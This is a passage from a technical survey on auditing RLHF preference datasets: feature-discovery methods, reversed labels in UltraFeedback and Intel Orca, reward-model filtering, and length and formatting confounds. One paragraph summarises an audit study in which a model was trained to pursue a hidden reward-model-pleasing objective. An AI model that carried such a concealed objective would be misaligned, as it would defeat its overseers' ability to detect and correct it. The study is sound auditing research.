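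The 10% cutoff also removes rare properties, which are the ones an auditor is most likely to have overlooked. Findeis and colleagues point out that social and cultural biases often affect small subsets of the data. To look for such biases, they generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs. They then selected suspicious ones by hand, including some that seldom applied, and tested these on about 13,000 pairs. One principle, which favoured responses that put neutrality above information, matched 58% of the relevant labels in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on controversial topics, but only 41% in Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena), a public voting site.

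Feedback Forensics, the app whose strength measure appeared earlier, builds on this algorithm. It can use the same steps to propose traits, but it reports a result for each trait instead of one for a whole constitution. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) mostly tested traits they had compiled by hand, so their experiments tested the measurement of traits more than their discovery.

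Their most useful comparison for an auditor uses MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo labelled each pair. All favoured longer responses, with a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules. Labels for the same responses can therefore reward a trait more or less strongly depending on who provides them.

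The app can also replace the preference label with a rule that always picks the response from a particular model. If a dataset's chosen responses all come from one model, an auditor could use this option to list the other traits that set that model's writing apart.

### Measuring what a reward model picked up

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examine the scores of a reward model trained on the pairs. They distinguish target features, which the designers want to reward, from spoiler features, which the reward model may pick up by accident. GPT-4-Turbo marked the responses in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets, and the 17 spoilers included eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted this regression:

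$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

The reward model's score for response $t_i$ to prompt $i$ is $r(t_i)$, and $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the response has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for everything that the two responses to a prompt share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which Revel and colleagues call the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

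They ran the same regression on an earlier reward model trained on three other datasets but not on HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Without this comparison, an auditor might have concluded that HH-RLHF taught the reward model to favour eloquence.

The later model still gave the rejected response a higher score in 26% of pairs. Many of these labels look doubtful. Where both reward models contradicted the human label, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both reward models matched it. Biases that GPT-4-Turbo shares with the reward models could explain part of this gap.

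SEAL needs a list of features before it starts, and Revel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't systematically identify spoilers. An auditor can use it to measure how strongly a reward model favours a suspected property, but needs another way to find properties to test.

### Learning the differences from the responses

Movva and colleagues designed their method, WIMHF (short for "What's In My Human Feedback?"), to work without a starting list. It rests on a split of the data into three probability distributions. For a prompt $p$, responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, and a label $y$ that equals 1 if $r_A$ wins, the probability of a complete example is

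$$\Pr(p)\cdot \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Three factors describe a preference dataset: which prompts it contains, how the responses vary, and how annotators choose between them. A property that varies between paired responses is a measurable preference, because the labels could show whether people like it. If the property also predicts the labels, it is an expressed preference.

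A team can study which preferences a dataset can measure before paying for any labels. PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, both asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM drew responses from 21 models, and these differ mainly in style, tone and how readily they engage with the topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they suggest concrete steps or a change of mindset. The two sets of labels can therefore measure different preferences, even though the annotators received the same instruction.

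WIMHF first converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A person can't read this difference, so Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each difference from a small number of features. They allow 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when $r_A$ has more of it and negative when $r_B$ does. They train the network without the preference labels, so it learns how responses differ, not which ones people like.

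In the second step, GPT-5 names the features. It receives five pairs with large values for a feature and describes what separates the responses, producing five candidate descriptions from different samples. For each description, a smaller model then reads 300 held-out pairs and records which response fits it better, without seeing the feature's values. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's values. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity and discard the feature if the correlation isn't significant after a correction for multiple tests.

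The third step links each named feature to the labels with a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta\big)$$

The value of feature $j$ is $z_j$, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how strongly the feature predicts a win between responses of equal length. The researchers randomize the order of the responses, so the constant $\alpha$ should be close to zero. They convert the result into a change in win rate. In HH-RLHF, for example, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raises a response's win rate by 7 percentage points.

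Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, before applying WIMHF to seven datasets. Their results therefore can't show whether the datasets reward wrong answers to such questions, and an auditor still needs an outcome table to check that.

### How much of the preference does WIMHF capture?

Movva and colleagues tested how much information the features retain by using them to predict the labels. They measured the results by AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned on the same data averaged 0.766. A few readable features per pair therefore account for about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The remaining third comes from patterns that WIMHF didn't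 name, which could include an unwanted property.

Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred a response. WIMHF never used these explanations, so they offer an independent check on its features. In 5,000 pairs, an LLM judge found that 60.4% of explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The high baseline suggests that many explanations or features are general enough to match by accident.

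Movva and colleagues also compared their method, WIMHF, with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. With length controlled, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both sets into the same regressions, 34 of WIMHF's features and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's remained significant, so each method found something the other had missed. For example, Inverse Constitutional AI missed LMArena's preference for unsafe responses. But it did better on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its features were significant in the joint regression, compared with four of WIMHF's.

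A different comparison favours language models as a source of candidates. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several discovery methods on 14 tasks, such as predicting which jokes and stories readers will upvote. ExperiGen, in which a language model proposes hypotheses and tests them over several rounds, did better on 13 of the tasks than HypotheSAEs, an earlier sparse-autoencoder method by some of the WIMHF researchers. The comparison was uneven, since ExperiGen supplied about 120 criteria per task and HypotheSAEs only 20. The texts were also mostly single works instead of paired chatbot responses. Still, the results give an auditor good reason to try both approaches.

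The same study confirms that named criteria miss some of what predicts story upvotes. The researchers' criteria and those from the other methods together reached an AUC of 0.703, while a model trained on the full text reached 0.792. Correcting that model for known spurious features lowered its AUC by about 0.05, which still left it ahead of the criteria.

### Datasets with opposite preferences

WIMHF learns separate features for each dataset, so Movva and colleagues needed another way to compare datasets. They took a set of general features and had an LLM judge look for them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets, again controlling for length. Several features changed sign:

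- Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate in the Reddit and LMArena data but lowered it in HH-RLHF.
- An informal, expressive tone did well in LMArena, while in PRISM it was the most strongly penalized feature in the comparison.
- Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, and Community Alignment's annotators preferred the opposite.
- HH-RLHF rewarded refusals of violent or illegal requests, although LMArena's voters tended to reject refusals.

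Developers often mix such datasets. In a linear model, opposite preferences partly cancel, and the direction of the first training step can depend on how many pairs each dataset contributes. But if prompts from Reddit look different from prompts in PRISM, a real model can learn to joke on one kind of prompt and stay serious on the other. Overall averages can't show whether a model would learn this distinction from the data, so an auditor also has to find out which prompts each preference appears on.

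### Finding where the pairs reward a property

Bhalla and colleagues built two pipelines to find such properties. Both use a sparse autoencoder trained on internal vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, the model they later train on the preference pairs. The candidate properties are therefore concepts that this model already represents. Individual features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they cluster features that tend to activate together.

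The first pipeline starts with the prompts. For each pair, it calculates how strongly the prompt expresses each cluster of prompt features and how much the chosen response differs from the rejected one on each cluster of response features. For prompt cluster $k$ and response cluster $m$, it then computes

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \text{ in } S_k} d_{im} \;-\; \frac{1}{n - n_k}\sum_{i \text{ not in } S_k} d_{im}$$

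The set $S_k$ contains the $n_k$ pairs, out of $n$, whose prompts express cluster $k$ most strongly. The term $d_{im}$ is the chosen-minus-rejected difference in pair $i$. The formula subtracts the average difference outside the set from the average inside it. A large positive $\Delta_{k,m}$ means that the preference for the response features is stronger for these prompts than for others. One prompt cluster in Dolci, an open preference dataset, consisted of requests for taboo or illicit fiction.

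Refusals show why the split is necessary. In the invented datasets below, 400 pairs contain exactly one refusal, half on unsafe prompts and half on harmless ones. Each refusal counts as +1 if it was chosen and −1 if it was rejected.

| What the pairs reward | Refusal wins, unsafe prompts | Refusal wins, harmless prompts | Overall win rate of refusals | $\Delta$ for unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
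| Refusing only unsafe requests | 180 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 50% | +1.6 |
| Refusing only harmless requests | 20 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 50% | −1.6 |
| Refusing everything | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 90% | 0 |

An overall count can't distinguish the first dataset, which most designers would want, from the second, which is close to the worst possible. Comparing by prompt type separates them, because the first dataset averages +0.8 for unsafe prompts and −0.8 for harmless ones, and the signs are reversed in the second.

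The third dataset shows a limitation of comparing a cluster with the rest of the data, which is that the comparison removes any pattern that holds throughout the dataset. Bhalla and colleagues remove such patterns deliberately, because longer chosen responses can activate more features everywhere. But the comparison also hides a preference for refusals if the dataset rewards every refusal equally, so an auditor should report the overall count as well.

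The second pipeline starts with the responses and searches for the parts of the dataset that reward or penalize a given feature. It first groups pairs by the concepts in their responses, adding up the activity on the chosen and rejected sides so that the labels don't affect the grouping. One group might contain pairs in which either response discusses religion. If the pipeline grouped pairs by the difference between the two sides, it would put pairs together because the chosen response had the feature, and the later test would only rediscover how the pairs were grouped.

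With the groups fixed, the pipeline scores each feature as +1 if only the chosen response has it, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. It averages these scores over the features in a cluster and compares each group of pairs with the rest of the dataset.

The researchers then repeat the calculation on two separate halves of the data and keep a result only if it has the same sign in both. This removes unstable findings, but a result with no real effect behind it would still pass about half the time. An auditor who searches thousands of combinations should also require significance in the second half, as UNMASK does.

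Bhalla and colleagues trained a model on Dolci and found that the response-based predictions matched the model's changes more closely than the prompt-based ones did. This was partly because many prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data.

### What a correlation leaves open

The features and principles that these searches find correlate with the labels but may not have influenced the annotators. Movva and colleagues can't be sure that any of their features did. Findeis and colleagues add that several constitutions may explain the same labels equally well, and that none of them proves how the annotators reasoned. *Feedback Forensics* therefore defines a trait as "encouraged" if it correlates with the preferences, whatever the annotators intended.

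Since training uses only the pairs, properties that correlate with the preferred responses are enough to describe what the pairs reward. But the auditor can't use these correlations to predict what a model will do on prompts unlike those in the dataset.

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasize sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower than others of similar length. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that the prompts had little to do with sustainability, so people were probably rejecting an irrelevant topic. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these pairs might learn to stay on topic, or it might learn to avoid sustainability even when a user needs to hear about it. The labels fit both lessons, and only pairs in which sustainability is relevant could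 distinguish them.

Overlap between features creates a similar ambiguity. WIMHF's main regression tests one feature at a time and controls only for length, so two features that usually appear together can both seem responsible for the same effect. Movva and colleagues checked this by fitting the ten strongest features together in each of five datasets, and 47 of the 50 remained significant. This rules out complete redundancy among those features, but they could still share a cause that none of them describes.

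To test a cause, a researcher has to change one property and hold the others fixed. Revel and colleagues tried this on a reward model by having a language model rewrite the tone of 1% of HH-RLHF's pairs while preserving the meaning. Among pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels hadn't changed, the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Making the chosen response less positive multiplied the odds of a new disagreement by 1.13. This is better evidence that positive tone affects the reward model's scores, although a rewrite can change other things too. It doesn't show that positive tone affected the people who labelled the pairs.

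### Do the searches find what someone planted?

The most direct test of a search is to plant a property in the data and see whether an auditor who hasn't been told about it can find it. Published experiments mostly test something easier. Findeis and colleagues recovered known rules from their synthetic data, but those rules determined all 30 labels, whereas a real confound may affect only a few pairs in a thousand. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as frequent talk of goblins in 5% of Dolci's pairs. They then built a detector from examples of each trait, so the experiment tested whether they could suppress a trait they already knew about, not whether their search would have found it.

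Spangher and colleagues planted an artifact to test their audit for spurious features. They added a footnote mark to 55% of popular Reddit jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, so the mark alone predicted popularity with an AUC of 0.70. They then wrote two criteria that detect the mark. One described it literally, and the other disguised it as a matter of craft, calling it "typographic closure after the punchline".

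Several statistical tests exposed both criteria. Length and formatting, including the mark itself, explained 89% of the variation in the disguised criterion's scores and all of the variation in the literal one's. Both criteria also correlated with the output of a classifier that used only short runs of characters. Among jokes that all had the mark, or all lacked it, their AUC fell to 0.50. These tests flagged none of the 112 criteria that described genuine quality. A further test, which shuffles the words of each joke to see whether a criterion still works, did not detect the mark because shuffling moved it away from the end of the text.

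The researchers also resampled the jokes so that popular ones tended to be more recent. The audit detected this too, because the posting date predicted popularity with an AUC of 0.75 overall but only 0.53 among jokes from the same period.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers wrote the criteria that pointed to the footnote mark. They showed that the audit can recognize an artifact once someone has proposed it, which is easier than finding it unprompted. Statistics alone flagged only six of 68 other criteria that the researchers regard as spurious. A language model caught the rest by judging whether each criterion described a work's quality or how the work was collected. Spangher and colleagues argue that no statistic can replace this judgment, because someone has to decide whether a community values a property such as length.

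An accidental artifact in the same project better illustrates how discovery can work. The researchers had collected finalists from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest from one source and the other entries from another. A classifier distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.996, which is implausibly high for a judgment about humour. The finalists had curly quotation marks, while the other entries had straight ones or none. The AUC dropped to 0.730 after a first round of cleaning, and a later check found more differences in punctuation. A suspiciously accurate classifier can therefore reveal that a problem exists before anyone has identified it.

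Rare artifacts are harder to catch this way. In a collection of 141,644 titles of proposed code changes, 85 contained an automatic notice that revealed the label. The notice wasn't among the character sequences the classifier relied on most, so the researchers caught it only with a separate check for fixed phrases.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to a blind search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, although they audited a model rather than a preference dataset. They trained a language model to produce whatever reward models supposedly favour, even when the reward models favour it by mistake. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three uncovered the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the data. The fourth team could only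 send the model prompts and failed. Since the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much they could have found from the data alone. The data also included documents describing the reward models' supposed errors, so a text search could find a direct explanation, which a preference dataset would rarely contain.

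## Which datasets marked the worse response as chosen?

The best-documented case of reversed labels comes from UltraFeedback, which contains about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 rated each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and also wrote a critique with a single overall score. In 2023, a Hugging Face team used the overall scores to build preference pairs for Zephyr, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the team paired each prompt's highest-scoring response with a random one of the other three.

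Some overall scores were badly wrong. The critique was highly negative, but the stored score was very high, usually the maximum of 10.

The recipe turned such errors into reversed pairs almost automatically, because it picked the response with the highest listed score as the chosen one. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 8, 7, 6 and 1, but the file lists the last one as a 10. The worst response then becomes the chosen one, and the rejected response is better whichever one the team draws. An error in the other direction does less damage. If the file lists the best response as a 1 instead of an 8, the response that deserves a 7 becomes the chosen one, and the pair is reversed only if the team draws the best response as the rejected one, which has a one-in-three chance of happening.

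### How Argilla found the error

Argilla, which makes data-labelling software, came across the problem while studying UltraFeedback for a new tool. Its staff sorted the pairs by the chosen response's score and saw that some responses at the top of the list were clearly worse than their scores suggested. They then displayed GPT-4's critiques next to the responses and found that the critiques plainly contradicted the scores.

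They soon found hundreds of cases and told UltraFeedback's developers and the Zephyr team about the bug. In a note on the error, Argilla reported about 2,000 problematic examples. Zephyr's training set has 61,100 pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), so the error affected roughly 3% of them if each example belongs to a different pair.

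Each of these errors rewarded a response that GPT-4 had harshly criticized. Reward models can tolerate far more than three per cent label noise when it is random, but these errors weren't. DPO's weighting also means that a pair with an obviously bad chosen response can keep influencing the model after most other pairs have lost their influence.

### What Notus can and can't show

Argilla rebuilt UltraFeedback's pairs without waiting for a corrected version of the dataset, averaging the four separate ratings and ignoring the overall score. It then used Zephyr's DPO recipe to train a new model, Notus, released on 1 December 2023. According to dvilasuero's edit to the model card, the Hugging Face team ran its own experiment to check the new pairing method.

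Notus and Zephyr differ only in their preference data. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges each answer against a reference model's, Notus won 91.4% of its comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6%, a difference of about seven answers out of 805. Zephyr scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, which also uses an LLM judge, with 7.34 against 7.30. Notus had the better average on seven academic benchmarks, 52.9 against 52.2.

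One of those seven was TruthfulQA, where Zephyr scored three points higher. Neither score is reliable, because UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, as researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed out to Argilla. Without that benchmark, Notus's lead on the academic tests grows from 0.7 to 1.4 points.

These results are weak evidence of how much harm the score error did, because the new pairs differ from Zephyr's in many more places than the faulty records. Argilla reports that the chosen response changed for about half of the prompts, or some 30,000 pairs, which is 15 times the number of known errors. To isolate the error's effect, someone would have to correct the 2,000 records, keep the overall scores for everything else, and train again. Argilla described the choice between corrected overall scores and averaged ratings as an open question.

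The 50% figure is arguably more important than the bug. Two random picks from four responses would differ 75% of the time. GPT-4's overall scores and its averaged ratings agree more often than that, but they still select different winners for half of the prompts, even though the same model produced both. Ties probably explain some of the disagreement. A developer who describes the chosen responses only as "the ones GPT-4 preferred" hasn't said which score was used, and that choice determines half of the pairs. How to combine the ratings is also a question of values, which *Helpful or Safe?* examines for conflicts between helpfulness and safety.

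### The stronger model doesn't always win

Nobody compared the responses when labeling the 12,859 pairs in the Intel Orca dataset. The chosen response always comes from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, on the assumption that these models write the better answer. Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset* describes how the company tested that assumption.

Argilla shuffled the two responses in each pair so their order wouldn't reveal which was chosen, then had GPT-4 Turbo rate both and explain its ratings. If the originally rejected response scored higher, Argilla swapped the labels. It counted pairs with equal or missing ratings as ties.

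| Result | Pairs (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original label confirmed | 6,900 | 53% |
| Tie | 4,000 | 31% |
| Label reversed | 2,000 | 16% |

The assumption therefore held for only about half of the pairs. When GPT-4 Turbo picked one response over the other, its pick contradicted the label more than a fifth of the time.

The number of reversals is uncertain. GPT-4 Turbo belongs to the same family as the models that wrote the chosen responses, and if it favours that family's style, the true number is higher. Argilla also had each pair judged in only one order. Shuffling prevents any bias towards the first response from systematically helping either side, but such a bias can still decide individual pairs, so some of the reversals may be mistakes. Judging every pair in both orders would expose them.

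Argilla then filtered out the ties, the pairs whose chosen response scored below 8, and the questions that also appear in the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. This left 5,922 pairs. Argilla reports that a model trained on them performed better than the same model trained on all 12,859. The last two filters removed about 3,000 pairs that weren't ties, which is more than the number of swapped labels, so the improvement can't be credited to the swaps alone.

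### How many labels are wrong if a reward model rejects a quarter of them?

Djuhera and colleagues checked much more data, using the reward model FsfairX. They covered five datasets: TuluDPO (272,898 pairs), ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. In every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs, FsfairX scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs.

Agreement was higher for the fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because of how its developer made the pairs. Each rejected response is a program with a deliberately inserted bug, so the labels don't depend on anyone's taste. But the working versions also contain explanatory comments, and in some pairs the comments are the only difference. FsfairX could therefore score the chosen response higher in many pairs because of its comments, even if it detected none of the bugs.

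Near-ties could account for much of the disagreement in the other four datasets. FsfairX gives finely graded scores, so it almost always ranks one response above the other, even when the two are about equally good. In the Orca results, for example, if GPT-4 Turbo's 4,000 ties were broken at random, it would agree with the original label in about 69% of pairs, close to the rates that Djuhera and colleagues found, even though it actually disagreed with only 16% of the labels. In HelpSteer, whose pairs come from averaged human ratings, the differences between the two responses' scores cluster around zero, which also suggests that many pairs were close.

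The reward model makes mistakes too. Let $a$ be the share of labels that are right and $b$ the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. If their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

$$A = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

The agreement rate between a reward model and a dataset's labels can't show, on its own, how many of the labels are wrong. Agreement of 75% could mean that every label is right and the reward model is 75% accurate, or that the reward model is perfect and a quarter of the labels are wrong. It could also mean that both are right about 85% of the time, in which case only half of the disputed pairs have a wrong label. For UltraFeedback, Djuhera and colleagues cite figures that make a perfect reward model implausible. People agreed with the dataset's labels 59–68% of the time, and the dataset developers' own reward model was 66–71% accurate.

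### Does better performance prove that the labels were wrong?

Djuhera and colleagues also removed the disputed pairs from each of the five datasets and trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the rest. The average score over 14 benchmarks rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Shrinking a dataset doesn't always help, though. On a sixth dataset, HelpSteer3, dropping the disputed pairs raised the averages by 0.7 and 0.4 points, but keeping only the pairs with the largest score gaps lowered them by 1.1 and 0.7.

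This is fairly good evidence that the disputed pairs were worse training data than the others, but it doesn't show that their labels were reversed. In the example where the labels and the reward model are both right 85% of the time, removing the disputed pairs raises the share of correct labels to 97%, even though half of the removed labels were correct. Removing near-ties could also help, since they add noise. Djuhera and colleagues only dropped pairs; a sharper test would be to swap the labels of the disputed pairs and train on them. Swapping should beat dropping if most of the labels were wrong, but if half were right, the swapped labels would be no better than the originals.

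Their main result is a new mixture called UltraMix, and its recipe has several more steps:

1. Keep pairs with a clear, well-written prompt that isn't very easy, provided that FsfairX scores the chosen response higher.
2. Within each dataset, drop the pairs whose chosen responses have the lowest scores. The cutoff is the bottom quarter for most datasets and the bottom 80% for the code pairs.
3. Remove duplicate prompts, which leaves about 170,000 pairs.
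4. Add back about 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, then 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning, some with weaker prompts.

The result has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. It beat TuluDPO's average on all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues trained. They also tested parts of the recipe separately on two of the models:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
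|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| TuluDPO without disputed pairs | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| Mixture with only the reward-model filter | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| UltraMix recipe without the reward-model filter | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Removing the disputed pairs from TuluDPO closes a little under half of UltraMix's lead for Llama and just over a third for Qwen. The same filter alone, applied to a mixture drawn from all five datasets, gives a worse result than unfiltered TuluDPO, but leaving it out of the full recipe lowers the score by more than three points. The filter's effect evidently depends on what else is in the mixture, so UltraMix's success isn't a measure of how many labels were wrong.

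The benchmarks are also an indirect test because they mostly measure knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, while UltraFeedback and HelpSteer were designed to reward qualities such as honesty and coherence too. With Llama, UltraMix's largest gain over TuluDPO was on TruthfulQA, whose prompts appear in UltraFeedback and so probably in the mixtures built from it. Excluding TruthfulQA reduces UltraMix's lead from 2.1 to 1.7 points, which is still a clear improvement.

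### What reading the recipes would have missed

Argilla found that some of the stored GPT-4 scores were wrong by comparing two fields of the same record that should have agreed. The recipe, "Choose the response with the highest GPT-4 score", was reasonable, and studying it would not have revealed the error. The method took little effort, and it worked because the errors were concentrated at one end of the scale. A random sample of 96 pairs would have contained about three of them, which a reader could easily have dismissed as odd judgments by GPT-4. If the faulty scores had been spread between 5 and 8, sorting by score would probably not have exposed them either.

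The Intel Orca recipe has an obvious weakness, which is that nobody compared the responses before labeling them. Reading the recipe doesn't reveal how often the chosen response fails to be better, or that ties are twice as common as reversals. The difference between ties and reversals affects the remedy, because swapping the labels of a tied pair achieves nothing.

The FsfairX reward model can be run on any dataset, including those with no critiques or scores to cross-check, and it can flag individual pairs to read. Its overall agreement rate with a dataset's labels is much less useful for finding errors, because the 2,000 UltraFeedback errors would have lowered that rate by about three percentage points at most, too little to stand out among datasets whose rates range from 70% to 80%. An auditor would do better to sort the pairs by how far the model scores the rejected response above the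 chosen one, and read those with the largest gaps first.

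## When have pairs rewarded length, format or the source model instead of quality?

Even correctly labelled pairs can contain confounds, and the best-studied one is length. Language models often write longer answers after training on human feedback, and early researchers mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length.

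### How much of the gain was length?

The researchers used three datasets. WebGPT has human votes on answers to open questions, and Stack takes its labels from upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites. In RLCD, a program made the pairs by prompting a model differently for each response, for example by asking for an unhelpful one. For each dataset, they trained a reward model, then used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

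The average WebGPT answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 after training. To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token length bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins made up only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from answers getting longer. Stack's answers were already close to the length limit before training, so they had less room to grow.

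The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except the length of answer $y$:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest at a target length $L$, which they set between 120 and 250 tokens. Language models acting as annotators compared the results with answers from the starting model:

| Dataset | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward | Win rate of the longest of eight starting-model answers |
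|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may themselves favour long answers, but the last column suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer on average than the length-trained model's answers but won less often. Training for length while penalizing drift from the starting model seems to have also made the answers more descriptive.

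The pairs favored length only modestly, as always picking the longer response would match 55.7% of WebGPT's labels, 59.6% of Stack's and 63.1% of RLCD's. WebGPT had the smallest imbalance, but its reward model had the strongest correlation between score and length, at 0.72. That model also ranked only 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly. The researchers tracked its confidence on each training pair and found that it stayed close to undecided on most. Its confident predictions mostly followed length, even when they were wrong. Evidently, a weak length signal can dominate when a model can learn little else from the pairs, so a 56% win rate for longer responses isn't necessarily harmless.

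*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model family, reports that the chosen response was the longer one in a significant portion of the developers' unfiltered data.

### Testing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models and LLM judges by changing one feature at a time. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to inflate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions, so GPT-4o had rewritten both answers in each pair. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the standard.

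The preference models favoured the inflated version in more than 60% of cases. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, but the results varied greatly by feature. For each feature, the models' rate should be compared with the human rate rather than with 50%. Reward models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often, so this preference is not much of a fault by the study's standard. Reward models preferred the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, but people did so only 20.9% of the time. For the longer version, the rates were 60.1% for reward models and 33.7% for people.

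To find the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues tabulated the outcomes for each feature in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, on which all four of their reward models had been trained. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models exaggerate such imbalances. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

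The evidence for this origin is uneven. Length and vagueness had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's votes on the rewritten pairs, and people mostly disliked the longer or vaguer versions. The labels alone therefore don't easily explain why the reward models scored long and vague answers higher.

The proposed fix adds new pairs to the training data. The researchers took pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of the results per feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores barely changed. The changes for each feature, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

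| Feature | Preference for the inflated version | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models hadn't favoured the feature more than people did, so reducing the preference overcorrected it. The experiment shows that a few hundred pairs can weaken a preference, but not that the original pairs created it.

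### How few formatted responses does it take?

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formatting in four collections of preference data. Each cell gives the figure for preferred responses, then the figure for the others:

| Data | Labels from | Average words | Contains a list | Contains bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow mixture | Mixed sources | 167 / 140 | 15.0% / 10.8% | 2.4% / 1.7% |
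| LMSYS arena | People | 192 / 160 | 38.8% / 31.7% | 7.6% / 4.5% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 61.7% / 50.0% | 42.8% / 16.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 34.5% / 27.9% | 3.2% / 2.6% |

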